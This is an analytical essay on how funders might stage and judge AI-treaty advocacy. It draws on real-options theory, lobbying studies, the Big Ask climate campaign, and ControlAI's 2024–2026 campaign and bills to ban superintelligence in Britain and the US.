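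Waiting to start the pilot is worse still, unless the group learns something from the delay. If the group postpones the original pilot for a year in which the opportunity has a 30% chance of closing, the plan's value falls from 1.4 to 0.98. The forum post *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* argues that delay can shrink an action's benefits or miss a key window. Waiting can be better than acting now only if people expect to be better informed later or expect the action to become more beneficial.

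Short timelines alone don't justify paying for everything at once, because a deadline favors full commitment only if that commitment already has a positive expected value. In the example, building the full inspection program without a pilot has an expected value of −2, so a funder who thinks the pilot will take too long should do nothing. That value would be positive if success were worth 60 instead of 40. Building Pindyck's factory already has a positive expected value, so the firm should build now if waiting carries more than about a 22% chance of losing the opportunity.

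| Chance that the opportunity closes during the pilot | Pilot first, success worth 40 | Build at once, success worth 40 | Pilot first, success worth 60 | Build at once, success worth 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | +1.4 | −2 | +4.6 | +2 |
| 30% | +0.68 | −2 | +2.92 | +2 |
| 60% | −0.04 | −2 | +1.24 | +2 |

If success is worth 60, building at once is the better plan when the chance of closing is above about 46%. Someone who tells a funder there is no time for a pilot should therefore be able to explain why the full program is worth funding on today's evidence.

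### Failure that nobody can prove

All these values assume that the funder stops after a bad result. If the funder always builds the program anyway, the plan is worth −3 again. If the funder builds it after about a third of the bad results, the pilot is worth nothing.

Adner and Levinthal think that organizations will often fail to stop a project when their own work can affect its result. They call this situation "act and see" and contrast it with the "wait and see" of a financial option, whose owner can see its market price, can't raise the value of the underlying share, and loses the option on a fixed date. If customers reject a company's new technology, the company can look for other customers, and if its engineers miss a target, they may reach it with more time and money. The company can prove that the project works somewhere by succeeding, but it can't prove that the next attempt would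 fail, however many have failed already.

The treaty group would have the same problem. If a Canadian ministry rejected its inspection method, the group could redesign the method, approach Norway or wait for an election. Each might be sensible, and nobody could show that it was hopeless.

Executives and project managers also see a project differently. An executive with ten projects can tolerate losing one, but the manager of that project may lose a career. Adner and Levinthal describe this as the difference between "holding the option" and "being the option". Managers at one technology firm told them about a "death row" of projects that the firm had agreed to end but repeatedly let continue.

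Adner and Levinthal propose limiting in advance which targets a project may pursue, by what methods and for how long. They admit that the company may then have to throw away unexpected discoveries. Under a strict rule like this, Paul Graham would never have moved on from art galleries to online shops. An organization therefore can't follow effectuation fully and also have the firm stopping points that make options cheap. Adner and Levinthal conclude that real options suit well-defined investments, such as an overseas factory, better than open-ended exploration.

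### McGrath's reply and the rest of the debate

McGrath and colleagues answered that this definition is much too narrow. Abandoning a project is only one kind of flexibility, and a project with an open target creates more future choices than one with a fixed target. They also argue that people learn what counts as failure as they work, so a rule written at the start relies on less knowledge than they will have later. They compare a project to a ship looking for gold up an unmapped river, whose captain can't sensibly set a date for turning back before learning how the river bends and how strong the current is.

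Their real example is a company that wanted to offer services in public places using Bluetooth. In 2001 its project team planned a large, irreversible investment, assuming that millions of people would own suitable devices within three years. After McGrath became involved, the team decided to start with small markets, where customers would pay it to solve an existing problem with existing technology. The company later shut down the separate venture and made the project part of another business. McGrath and colleagues say that the smaller commitment made this change easier, which seems likely. However, this is a single case in which McGrath advised the team, and it doesn't show that the team would have stopped without outside advice.

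They also blame disasters such as Webvan, an online grocer, on a lack of disciplined options reasoning, and say that such cases don't count against the theory. This reply is weaker, because it would let supporters call every failure to stop a misuse of the theory. In *Real options and real tradeoffs* (2004), Adner and Levinthal objected that their critics were treating a real trade-off as merely a problem of implementation. Their objection seems right, since better management can make it easier to stop but can't determine whether a team's latest surprise is worth pursuing.

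In another reply, *Real options pricing and organizations* (2004), Kogut and Kulatilaka suggested that organizations invent rules of thumb to counter their biases, because ignoring valuable options hurts them. This may be truer of companies than of campaigns, which can survive for years without succeeding. *Do Real Options Lead to Escalation of Commitment?* (2004), also a reply, argued that continued spending on failing projects occurs mostly outside unregulated for-profit organizations. If so, an AI safety group funded by donations has more reason to worry about Adner and Levinthal's objection than the companies they were writing about.

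Two decades later, *Deepening the real options debate* said the exchange had left the impression that real options lost, and that their use in management research had then begun to stagnate. It defends the theory as a way of finding the best sequence of decisions, and argues that planners can include their own biases in the calculation. In the inspection example, if the funder expects to give in and continue after one bad result in five, the pilot is worth about 0.5 instead of 1.4. A funder who has never closed a project should probably assume a higher rate of giving in.

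### What happens to staged projects

Evidence from companies mostly supports the worry about stopping. *Stage-Gate Escalation* examined the phone maker Sony Ericsson, where projects had to pass a series of reviews meant to keep early commitments small. At first, nobody knew enough to disprove a project's business case. Later, when they had better information, people were focused on finishing the project and tended not to update the case. When they did lower their estimates, the project attracted more attention within the company, which seemed to make cancellation less likely. The researchers found the same pattern in data from a second company.

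Staging may still be useful. *Real Options Logic Revisited* found that companies that committed resources in stages had higher sales of new products, but that small initial commitments had no direct effect on sales. *Firm-level effects of staged investments in innovation* (2020) studied 2,790 German firms and found that staging led resource-rich firms to start and abandon more projects than resource-poor ones. Neither result shows whether the firms abandoned the right projects. The start-up founders who learned to test their theories did stop more readily, but founders can stop without persuading a committee.

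A small first stage can also cause the failure it is supposed to detect. *Get Fat Fast* describes how this can happen in software development, where managers often underestimate the work and overestimate how many productive people they have. A low initial budget then puts the team under severe time pressure, people leave, and the remaining team falls further behind. The company may cancel a project that would have succeeded with a larger team.

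The treaty group could make this mistake by asking two engineers to do the work of four. Suppose the understaffed pilot gives a good result for only 50% of the programs that would succeed, down from 80%, and still does so for 30% of those that would fail. The plan would then be worth −0.4. Doubling the pilot's budget to 2 would raise the plan's value to +0.4 if it restored the pilot's accuracy.

### Work that is useful only in some futures

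Methods for verifying an AI treaty are useful mainly if governments seriously negotiate one. Suppose there is a 20% chance that they will, and that a working method would then be worth 40. The group can do the early research now for 1 and finish the method for 10 once talks begin. These are the same numbers as before, but here the 1 pays for research the group needs in order to be ready in time. The group doesn't need a pilot to find out whether talks have begun, because that will be public.

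If the group could always produce a method quickly enough after talks began, it should spend nothing until then, and waiting would be worth 20% × 30 = 6. Early research makes sense only because some abilities take time to build. *Resource Allocation and Firm Boundaries* (2017) makes this point about companies, which must invest ahead of an opportunity when their later choices depend on what they have already built.

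Suppose a group that started late would have only a 50% chance of finishing in time. Waiting would then be worth 20% × (50% × 40 − 10) = 2, while early research is worth −1 + 20% × 30 = 5. Early research is better unless a late start would have at least an 87.5% chance of finishing in time.

The group should therefore do the slow parts first. Building a tamper-resistant sensor and getting engineers from rival countries to trust it may take years, and governments can't speed this up much by spending more during a crisis. Translating manuals and training large numbers of inspectors can wait until talks begin. The 40 should also include only what the group adds, which is very little if a national laboratory will have an equally good method ready anyway.

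Much of Adner and Levinthal's objection does not apply to verification research. The group can define a target, such as detecting a large training run without reading the AI model itself, and test whether its sensor meets it. It also has little influence over when the US and China start to negotiate, so that part of the project is a "wait and see" situation. Persuading officials is much more open-ended, because the group can always try another official or another argument. A funder could reasonably pay the engineers in stages with strict technical targets, and give the people who meet officials more freedom within a fixed total budget.

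Several years without talks would not show that the research had failed, but the group would still have to decide whether to keep the method up to date as computer chips changed. Suppose this upkeep costs 1 unit a year. When talks begin, an up-to-date method is worth 30 units after the cost of finishing it, and a late start is worth 10. The difference is 20 units, so another year of upkeep is worthwhile if talks have more than a 5% chance of starting that year.

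## What the record of policy campaigns shows

The treaty group could judge whether talks have more than a 5% chance of starting in a given year by looking at how often governments change policy when someone presses them to.

### How often policy changes

Most research on lobbying starts from well-known fights and so leaves out the many campaigns that made no progress. To avoid this, Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues (2009), in *Lobbying and Policy Change*, sampled organizations from the reports that US law requires federal lobbying groups to file. More active organizations were more likely to be chosen. The researchers asked a lobbyist at each one to name the last federal issue that had crossed their desk, which produced 98 issues, ranging from trade with China to Medicaid's payments for social workers in nursing facilities. They interviewed more than 300 lobbyists and officials between 1999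 and 2002 and followed each issue for four years.

| Outcome | Issues after two years | Issues after four years |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 68 | 58 |
| Modest change | 13 | 13 |
| Significant change | 17 | 27 |

Policy changed on 40 of the 98 issues in four years. That is equivalent to a steady rate of about 12% a year, well above the group's 5%, but the actual rate fell over time. Policy changed on 31% of the issues in the first two years, and on only 15% of the remaining ones in the next two. The issues left after the first two years had probably been harder from the start. At the later rate, it would take about another nine years for policy to change on half of the 58 unchanged issues.

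A policy change is also not always a victory for those who sought one. On 22 issues, several sides wanted change but worked against each other. In the study's statistical model, a side seeking change had about a 24% chance of at least modest change within two years if the president's administration was not defending the existing policy, and about 6% if it was.

The treaty group can't apply any of these numbers directly. Most of the 98 issues concerned adjustments to one government's existing programs, while a treaty needs two rivals to agree to something new. The sample also came from one country over four years, and it probably undercounts disputes in courts and agencies. At best it shows that an annual chance of a few percent is not absurd for a cause that people are working on.

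Policy didn't change at all on most of these issues, but when it did, the change was usually large. The size of the changes is more surprising, because political scientists long believed that policy moves mainly in small steps. Of the 40 changes, 27 were significant, meaning that they had a large effect and that the people who wanted change got most of what they asked for. One new rule, for example, cut the sulfur allowed in gasoline by 90%. A typical modest change was a set of 22 small grants to help states begin screening infants' hearing.

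A campaign that asks for less may therefore not be much more likely to succeed. The evidence for this is weak, because nobody ran the same campaign with both a large demand and a small one. The evidence that campaigns take a long time is stronger. Lobbyists worked on 62 of the 98 issues for at least six years, so a funder who gives a campaign two years expects it to be unusually fast.

### Money and the president

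Money made little difference to who won. The side with more of a given resource, such as lobbying money, campaign contributions or members, won between 45% and 56% of the time.

Money may still affect policy outcomes, but its effect is hard to isolate. A rich campaign attracts rich opponents, and organizations spend more when they expect a serious fight. Rich and poor organizations also often work on the same side, so they win or lose together. One side had far more resources than the other on only 19 of the 98 issues. Of those, policy changed on five of the 12 where the richer side wanted change and on one of the seven where it didn't.

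The statistical model's results are slightly more encouraging for funders. Sides seeking change had a 17% chance of success within two years when their resources relative to their opponents were at the 20th percentile, and a 32% chance at the 80th. Resources may not have caused the whole difference, and after four years there was no clear relationship between resources and success.

The most powerful lobbies may be an exception. Sunlight Foundation's *How the Lobbying Top Tier explains an influence paradox* (2014) cites the political scientist Martin Gilens's finding that the positions of a small top tier of interest groups influence which policies governments adopt. This doesn't fit perfectly with the finding by Baumgartner and colleagues that a side gained no advantage from having lobbies from *Fortune* magazine's list of the most powerful. In both accounts, though, existing policy already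 reflects old victories, and a new campaign group has none to defend.

The president mattered much more than money. Significant change followed within four years on eight of the 12 issues where the administration pushed for it, but on only three of the 18 where the administration defended the existing policy. One of those three changed after a new president reversed the old one's position. Presidents may prefer causes that are already close to winning, so their support may not explain all of the difference.

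In one of the sampled issues, the side with fewer resources won with a president's help. AIDS activists and human rights groups wanted a license for cheap generic versions of patented AIDS drugs for use in Africa. The large drug companies opposed them, and the companies' side had more resources when the researchers added up everyone on each side. Congress dropped the proposal from a trade bill, but President Clinton put it into effect by executive order.

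President Trump rejected an AI slowdown in September 2026, so the treaty group's position is more like that of the 18 issues than the 12. The group would probably gain more from one adviser the president trusts than from a second fundraiser. It should also get to know people who might advise the next president.

### Why policy stands still and then jumps

Carter and Jacobs, in *Explaining Radical Policy Change*, apply two theories of sudden policy change to Britain. In the first, by the political scientist John Kingdon, three things develop mostly independently: the problems officials worry about, the solutions specialists have worked out, and politics, which includes elections, pressure groups and the public mood. A policy window opens when a pressing problem or a political event brings the three together. Someone Kingdon calls a policy entrepreneur must then attach a solution to the problem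 before attention moves on. In Kingdon's examples, windows typically last only a few months.

Frank Baumgartner, who also worked on the lobbying study, and Bryan Jones developed the second theory to explain the long quiet periods as well. Politicians can attend to only a few issues at a time. They leave each of the others to a small circle of officials and organizations that share an understanding of it and respond to most pressure with minor adjustments. Larger change becomes possible when people begin to see the issue differently, or when another institution gains the power to decide it. Newcomers then get a hearing, early successes attract more support, and pressure that had built up for years takes effect all at once. Baumgartner and Jones call this pattern punctuated equilibrium.

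Insiders are poor at predicting when opportunities for policy change will come. In 2001 a Cuban-American lobbyist who supported the US embargo on Cuba told Baumgartner and colleagues that Fidel Castro's government might collapse within a year. By late 2007 Castro had handed power to his brother, but the government and the embargo remained. The Progressive Policy Institute, commenting on the lobbying study, concluded that nobody, "not even the cleverest of lobbyists", really knows which issues will break or when. Some opportunities, such as elections and the expiry of farm bills, come on known dates, but an AI accident would not.

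A campaign that can't predict when a policy window will open has to prepare beforehand. Suppose windows close at random after an average of six months. A group that starts preparing when the window opens, and needs a year to write its proposal and find allies, has about a 14% chance of finishing in time. A group that has already done all but a month of the work has about an 85% chance.

Being ready matters less if windows last longer. The British window for climate policy stayed open for at least four years, longer than either theory predicts, and Carter and Jacobs think competition between the political parties kept it open. If windows lasted four years on average, the slow group would have a 78% chance and the prepared group 98%. But nobody can know in advance how long a window will last, and a year's delay might matter more for superintelligence than it did for climate policy.

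The same reasoning applies to allies. A group that can't tell who will be in office when the policy window opens needs allies in more than one party, and it has to build those relationships while the politicians are out of power and have time to meet.

One weakness of these theories is that researchers usually recognize a policy window after a policy has passed, so they learn much less about groups that prepared for years and never saw one. The theories give a good reason to be ready, but they don't show how often being ready leads to success.

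### Whether changes last

Laws can be very durable. Among more than 800 close referendums in US states since 1900, just under 80% of the measures that barely passed were in force a century later, compared with just under 40% of those that barely failed, many of which had passed on a later attempt. Because the two groups are otherwise much alike, comparing them helps show the effect of passing.

An organization that helps a measure pass narrowly can therefore claim a difference of about 40 percentage points after a century. If it claimed the full 80%, it would overstate its effect by a factor of two. The same record offers some comfort to narrow losers. Gill, Lang and Pearson-Merkowitz (2023), in *The aftermath of ballot box success and failure*, studied local referendums on preserving land. They found no systematic pattern in how places revised their proposals after a first defeat, but voters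 seemed to respond well to the revisions. The places that revised their proposals may also have had more skillful campaigners.

Whether a superintelligence treaty lasts a century matters less than whether it holds during the years when someone could otherwise build the technology. Treaties may also be more fragile than state laws, because if one government leaves, the others can lose their reason to stay.

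### The Big Ask

In late 2004, two staff members at the environmental group Friends of the Earth decided to campaign for a law that would force the British government to cut carbon emissions steadily. One of them, Bryony Worthington, was frustrated that Britain kept setting distant emissions targets and then falling behind on them. Childs helped run the campaign, so the detailed account he wrote with Carter, *Friends of the Earth as a Policy Entrepreneur*, may be generous, but ministers and journalists also gave the campaign much of the credit for the law.

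The campaigners had more reasons for doubt than for hope. Tony Blair, the prime minister, had just promised to put climate change high on the agenda of a summit in 2005. But protests over fuel prices had frightened the government in 2000, and the Conservative opposition had shown little interest in the climate. When Friends of the Earth asked other environmental groups for support, two preferred to wait and see, and Greenpeace rejected the idea. The campaign's first internal targets were 15,000 supporters by the end of 2007 and a law by 2010.

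The campaign, called the Big Ask, began in May 2005 with a two-page draft bill and a sponsor from each of the three main parties. It did not oppose nuclear power, because a dispute over it could have driven supporters away. Local groups collected postcards from voters, since about 200 postcards seemed enough to persuade a member of Parliament to sign a motion backing the bill.

Then the campaign had some luck. In December 2005 the Conservatives chose a new leader, David Cameron, who wanted to use the environment to improve the party's image. In 2006 David Miliband, a possible future prime minister, became environment secretary. Cameron endorsed the bill that September, and within six weeks Miliband announced that the government would legislate. By November, 412 of the 646 members of Parliament had signed the motion. The Climate Change Act became law in 2008, with only three members voting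 against it. The act set a tougher target for 2050 than the government's first draft had, but it didn't include the binding annual targets that Friends of the Earth wanted.

Friends of the Earth's effort was large for a charity. lgonza and a co-author, who compared British campaigns to judge ControlAI's, estimate that 10 to 20 of its 120 to 150 staff worked on influencing Parliament. Tony Juniper, the charity's director, recalled that it closed many of its other campaigns to pay for this one.

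Friends of the Earth had used much the same method in three earlier campaigns, on home energy and road traffic, with much less success. It tried to repeat the Big Ask abroad. Friends of the Earth Europe's *World's first climate law is a victory for people power* (2008) reported that the campaign was running in 16 other European countries. The British Foreign Office helped organize seminars about the new law. But the financial crisis pushed climate change down the agenda. In Hungary more than 400 civil society groups supported a draft bill, but the government withdrew it just before the 2010 election.

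This is fairly good evidence that timing mattered, though the campaigns also differed in other ways. The groups abroad were smaller, and individual politicians are harder to pressure in countries where people vote for party lists. Austria, Denmark, Finland, Ireland and Sweden later passed climate laws, but Carter and Childs don't try to establish whether the campaign contributed.

The victory may not last either. Carbon Brief's *Factcheck* (2025) describes growing attacks on the act from right-wing politicians who want to scrap the country's net-zero target.

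### Two American campaigns

*The Elusive Craft of Evaluating Advocacy* (2011), an essay by Steven Teles and Mark Schmitt in the Stanford Social Innovation Review, compares two campaigns that each tried to get a major law through the US Congress at about the same time. One succeeded and the other failed.

After a high-profile attempt at health care reform failed in the early 1990s, supporters kept going and invested hundreds of millions of dollars. Researchers worked out a plan in advance and gave it to presidential candidates. Foundations paid for years of talks with groups that could have blocked reform, such as small businesses. By 2007, donors had set aside tens of millions of dollars for local campaigns aimed at key legislators. Congress passed the Affordable Care Act in 2010.

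The other campaign wanted "cap and trade", a system in which the government limits total carbon emissions and companies trade permits to emit. Its supporters could point to the earlier success of tradable permits for sulfur dioxide in the United States. They worked for more than a decade, with help from a former vice president, an Oscar-winning film, many well-funded environmental groups and several large businesses, but their bill never reached the Senate floor.

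Teles and Schmitt suggest that the different results may have been "mainly a function of dumb luck". They don't match the two campaigns' budgets, so the comparison is rough, and some of what looks like luck may reflect differences between the politics of health and energy. But President Obama supported both bills, so White House backing alone can't explain the difference. The difference also doesn't need much explanation, because if two equally good campaigns each have an independent 30% chance of winning, exactly one of them will win 42% of the time.

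In all three cases, the campaigners had worked out a proposal before most politicians wanted one, but this was not enough for cap and trade or in Hungary.

### Judging the advocate instead of the campaign

Teles and Schmitt conclude that funders can rarely evaluate a single campaign. Many organizations contribute to any new law, and each has a reason to exaggerate its part. A method that worked once may stop working when opponents learn to counter it or everyone copies it. Phone calls to Congress, for example, lost most of their effect once every campaign was making them.

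Progress towards a law is also hard to measure before the law passes, because a cause can stall for decades and then advance suddenly. Early victories can harm the cause, because a small reform may satisfy politicians, exhaust supporters or prompt opponents to organize.

"The Elusive Craft of Evaluating Advocacy" recommends that funders judge the organizations that do the advocacy. A funder should ask whether an organization notices political changes early and drops tactics that have stopped working, and whether the people who matter on the issue listen to it. Grant officers have to know the field well enough to weigh biased accounts, as an intelligence analyst does. Funders should also spread their money over many organizations and strategies, and judge the whole portfolio over as long a period as they can.

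This is probably right about the difficulty, but when even good organizations usually lose, it is very hard to tell from defeats that an organization is mediocre. Suppose a good organization wins 10% of its campaigns and a mediocre one wins 5%, and a funder thinks an organization is equally likely to be either. After ten defeats in a row, the chance that it is good falls only from 50% to about 37%. If the organization ran its campaigns one at a time and each took six years, those ten defeats would take sixty years.

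Adaptability isn't much easier to observe. Teles and Schmitt acknowledge that organizations may judge their competitors for money too harshly and their friends too kindly. An organization can also call any retreat an adaptation, so a funder who tries to reward flexibility may reward a group that has only drifted from its goals.

Evaluators who replied in the Stanford Social Innovation Review offered a partial solution. They help advocates state their assumptions about how change will happen and later check which ones were wrong. Friends of the Earth could have written in 2005 that postcards from voters would persuade members of Parliament, and tested that assumption long before a law passed. A funder can learn from such a check even if the campaign fails for some other reason.

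Another approach is to score a campaign's prospects. Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Assessing Advocacy* describes a list of nine conditions, including effective champions and good timing. The Big Ask would probably have scored badly on timing in early 2005 and very well by September 2006. A funder who used the list only once could have turned down a campaign that was about to succeed, so it would be better to score campaigns every year.

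Spreading bets protects a funder when projects fail for different reasons, but AI treaty campaigns share a risk specific to AI. If somebody builds superintelligence in 2027, all the campaigns fail before a planned 2040 review could judge them. A funder can reduce this risk by including work that would be useful without a treaty, such as better security at AI companies.

### Where campaigners resemble founders

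Judged by the behaviors that Perry et al. (2012) list for telling effectual planners from causal ones, the Big Ask was a mixture.

The campaigners started with the particular law they wanted and worked backwards. Only the government could pass something so ambitious, party leaders could push the government, members of Parliament could push their leaders, and voters could push their members. The treaty group's list of conditions follows the same logic.

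The campaigners were more effective in how they found help. They relied on local groups that already knew how to lobby, and accepted free work from an advertising agency and money from a bank. The singer Thom Yorke's support attracted other celebrities. They also made good use of surprises. When someone leaked a weak draft of the government's climate strategy, they publicized it to win more support for their own bill.

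Friends of the Earth departed from effectuation in how it handled partners and losses. When other environmental groups were reluctant to join, it went ahead alone. An effectual planner would have taken their reluctance more seriously and might have changed the project until one of them joined. Friends of the Earth also eventually committed far more than its staff would have approved at the beginning, which annoyed colleagues who worked on food and farming. It then had trouble finding a new campaign that would keep its recruits involved.

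Campaigners also have to study their opponents more than effectual founders do. A founder who invents a new market may have no competitors yet, but almost anyone who tries to change a law will face opponents who benefit from the current one.

Friends of the Earth increased its commitment in steps, as in the real-options examples. It began with modest targets, raised them at the end of 2005 after progressing faster than expected, and moved more people to the campaign as support grew. The treaty group could likewise start with a small team on the campaign for a full ban. It should decide now what would justify moving all twelve people to that campaign, such as a public endorsement from the leader of a major party, because there may be little time to debate the move when that happens.

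## A test case: the campaign to prohibit superintelligence

Policy experts told ControlAI, whose goal is much the same as the treaty group's, that British politicians would not listen to talk of superintelligence, human extinction or binding regulation. Some advised it to campaign on AI's present harms instead. In 2024 ControlAI decided to approach the politicians about superintelligence anyway, and many of them did listen, but two years later neither Britain nor the United States has banned it.

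### From cold emails to Parliament

The experts were worried about the "Overton window", the range of ideas that politicians can support without seeming extreme. The designer of ControlAI's plan thought politicians were silent simply because hardly anyone had told them about the risk. If so, ControlAI needed to get meetings, explain the danger and give each lawmaker something to do about it, without spending years making the idea respectable.

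ControlAI had also learned little from its earlier campaigns on deepfakes, the EU's AI Act and Britain's 2023 AI safety summit, because it couldn't tell how much it had affected the results. Counting lawmakers' signatures would be much easier than measuring that effect.

In late 2024 ControlAI's staff began writing to lawmakers they had never met. They briefed those who agreed to meet and asked them to sign a statement. Later they asked signatories to speak publicly, and then to act in Parliament, for example by proposing an amendment. Like the treaty group, ControlAI had worked backwards from its goal. Its founder, Andrea Miotti (2026), wants informed lawmakers to pass national bans and a coalition of countries to enforce a wider ban with inspections and sanctions, as countries already do to limit the spread of nuclear weapons.

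lgonza and a co-author report that 125 lawmakers had signed by May 5, 2026, after sixteen months. Of these, 93 sat at Westminster, split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, and 32 sat in the devolved legislatures of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. About three of ControlAI's 9 to 15 employees worked on the British briefings. Roughly 48.5% of lawmakers who did not already support the campaign signed after a briefing.

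ControlAI wouldn't necessarily win over half of Parliament by meeting everyone, because lawmakers who accept a meeting with strangers about AI are probably more interested in it than most. The 48.5% rate also excludes lawmakers who signed by email or before their meeting began. ControlAI held a little over 160 meetings, which at that rate would produce about 80 signatures, so dozens of lawmakers probably signed without needing a briefing.

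Signatures also came more slowly after the first year. ControlAI gained about eight a month until early February 2026, when it had 112, and about four a month from then until May. Its staff may have already reached the most willing lawmakers, or they may have been busy with the later steps of the plan.

Those steps produced some activity in Parliament. ControlAI credits its work with two House of Lords debates in January 2026, though Hansard's *Superintelligent AI* (2026), from the official record of Parliament, shows that the one on January 26 was a round of questions to a minister. One peer pointed out that the government had promised in its manifesto to introduce binding rules for the most powerful AI, but had not even published a consultation 18 months later. The minister would not say when it might publish one.

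In March the Labour MP Alex Sobel and colleagues from three parties proposed an amendment that would let ministers shut down data centers or AI systems in an emergency. It included a definition of superintelligence, which could have been the first in any law, according to ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*. The Commons had not considered the amendment by early May.

### Eight other British campaigns

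To judge whether 125 signatures was a lot, lgonza and their co-author compared ControlAI with eight other campaigns. Both belong to Torchbearer Community, which some of ControlAI's staff founded and which collaborates with ControlAI. They also let ControlAI comment on a draft. They disclosed all this and published their figures, so readers can check the comparison.

They found that ControlAI had recruited about 94 lawmakers a year, or 31 per employee working on Parliament, and placed it near the top on both measures. But this ranking depends heavily on which lawmakers are counted. The table below compares ControlAI with the three most similar campaigns, counting only MPs. The figure for the Big Ask, Friends of the Earth's climate campaign, covers its first 18 months.

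| Campaign | What it asked MPs to do | MPs | MPs per year | Staff working on Parliament |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | Sign a statement on superintelligence | about 47 | about 35 | about 3 |
| Zero Hour | Back a particular climate and nature bill | 192 | about 35 | 1–2 |
| People's Pledge | Back a referendum on EU membership | 87 | 87 | 3–5 |
| The Big Ask | Sign a motion for a climate law | 412 | about 275 | 10–20 |

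On this count, ControlAI recruited MPs no faster than Zero Hour did, and it recruited fewer per employee than any of the other three. This slightly understates ControlAI's results, because the same three employees also recruited peers and members of the devolved legislatures. With peers included, ControlAI gained about 70 supporters a year at Westminster and Zero Hour about 45, although Zero Hour may have had only one person doing this work.

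The other five campaigns are harder to compare. Greenpeace collected pledges from voters, and the Palestine Solidarity Campaign signed up 1,152 local councillors in two months with an online form. The Conservative Environment Network and the charity Results UK mostly count lawmakers who have joined a group, and joining commits them to very little. The Net Zero Scrutiny Group was a group of MPs who wrote open letters with colleagues.

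In ControlAI's favor, it began without contacts in Parliament, celebrity supporters or public concern about its issue, while each of the other campaigns had at least one of these. The People's Pledge, for example, started when 61% of the public already wanted a referendum, and Boris Johnson signed within ten days. All eight were also well known and fairly successful, so a typical campaign would probably have done worse.

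However, ControlAI's request was probably less demanding than lgonza and the co-author suggest. Signatories agreed that superintelligent AI "would compromise national and global security", which was unusual for politicians to say, but they did not ask for a ban. They asked the government to introduce the binding regulation it had already promised, so a Labour MP could sign without opposing party policy. Zero Hour's supporters, by contrast, had to back a particular bill.

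### What a signature shows

When ControlAI's total reached 112 signatories in February 2026, one critic counted about 35 MPs among them, or roughly 5% of the 650 in the Commons. At the time, 33 MPs had signed another motion about AI, so the critic thought ControlAI's signatories might have little more in common than a general dislike of AI. The critic also doubted that discussions in the House of Lords meant much, since the Lords has limited power and discusses several subjects every day.

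The critic then searched for what five of the MPs, picked at random, had said about AI. Only Ben Lake, of the Welsh party Plaid Cymru, had spoken about superintelligence, and even he did not seem to treat it as a priority. The critic found either nothing from the others or comments on matters such as deepfakes and data centers' effect on the climate. Five MPs is a very small sample, but the result fits lgonza's figures. ControlAI's briefings had led to 20 public statements about extinction risk by May, or at most one for every six signatories.

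Another skeptic distinguished between politically easy acts and difficult ones. A lawmaker who has just learned of a danger may sign a vague statement, but they probably need to be convinced that the danger is real before they vote for a law that stops companies from making a great deal of money. ControlAI's plan had treated persuasion as the easiest step, and signatures on a statement can't establish whether it is still the easiest when the goal is a law.

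The plan's designer had gone further, accusing other AI safety organizations of avoiding honest talk about extinction. The first critic answered that ControlAI had not shown that its approach was better than theirs, which included seeking more funding for the government's AI Security Institute and improving tests of AI models. The critic also pointed out that Lake's speech relied on experiments by an organization that runs such tests.

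The designer replied that the article was meant to show that experts had wrongly called these subjects impossible to raise with politicians, not to evaluate ControlAI. Signatures were also meant to be an early step, followed by increasingly difficult public acts. A supporter added that 112 signatures might leave ControlAI only a factor of ten away from success. This is roughly true of MPs, since ten times 35 would be a majority, but the remaining MPs will probably be harder to recruit, and a majority of signatures would not by itself enact a law.

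ControlAI later had a better answer to the critic. Lake was due to lead the first debate on regulating advanced AI in the Commons chamber on November 19 (Davies, 2026). Des Browne, a former defense secretary, argued for a worldwide prohibition in a commentary published by the security think tank RUSI, calling it something "on which all governments should be able to agree" (Browne, 2026). The critic may have been right about most signatories, but a campaign can make a lot of progress with a few who do much more than sign.

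Those few don't all want the same thing. The Labour peer Luciana Berger leads ControlAI's campaign in the Lords. Interviewed for *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* (Ahmed, 2026), she defined success as major investment in Britain's own AI, formal recognition of superintelligence as a security threat, and "guardrails". A government could do all of that without banning superintelligence.

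### Where the bills stand

ControlAI drafted its *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* before it had anyone to introduce it. Sobel introduced the bill on September 8, 2026. It defines superintelligence as AI that could seriously damage national security by overpowering or evading the government, armed forces, intelligence services or police. Anyone who developed it intentionally or recklessly could go to prison for life, and a company could be fined £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever was greater. The same penalties would apply to automating AI research. The government would also have to seek an international ban.

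Three days later, more than 70 MPs and peers wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support the bill and ask him to pursue an international agreement while Britain chairs the G20 in 2027. The signatories included 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service (Stan, 2026, *More than 70 UK lawmakers ask Burnham to back a superintelligence ban*). The letter is stronger evidence than the earlier statement because its signatories asked for an actual ban, which the government opposed. But fewer lawmakers signed it, and at least a dozen of the 93 Westminster lawmakers who had signed the statement by May did not sign the letter.

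The government had already refused to back the bill. *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported that the government was still considering narrower measures on national security. At the Labour Party's 2026 conference, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, claimed that Britain had effectively banned superintelligence already, because it lacked the necessary data centers and its copyright law made it illegal to develop the most advanced language models. He added that he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". A lawyer quoted in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) thought his claim overstated the law. Copyright owners can sue a developer who trains AI on their work without permission, but that is not a ban on training.

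Private members' bills like Sobel's very rarely become law, as the law firm Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* notes. Parliament set November 13 for the bill's second reading, the first chance for MPs to debate its principles. MPs can put off such a bill without a debate by calling out "Object", as Hansard shows they did to a series of bills in July 2025. If Lake's debate on November 19 was the chamber's first on advanced AI, MPs did not debate Sobel's bill six days earlier. Without the government's support, the bill is very unlikely to pass.

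In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on September 23. The bill would permanently ban superintelligence, pause development of the most advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules, and allow prison sentences of up to 20 years for some violators. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reported that several AI company employees supported the bill but that it was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. The bill will lapse if it doesn't pass before the new Congress begins in January 2027.

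One objection is that the bill would ban much more than superintelligence. It covers any AI system with at least one of six "precursor" traits, such as the ability to automate AI research or greatly accelerate it. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) notes that the bill's sponsors have described today's models as able to automate such research. The bill's wording seems to support the objection. The sponsors may not mind much, since they also want a pause, but they could lose votes from people who fear superintelligence and use current AI every day.

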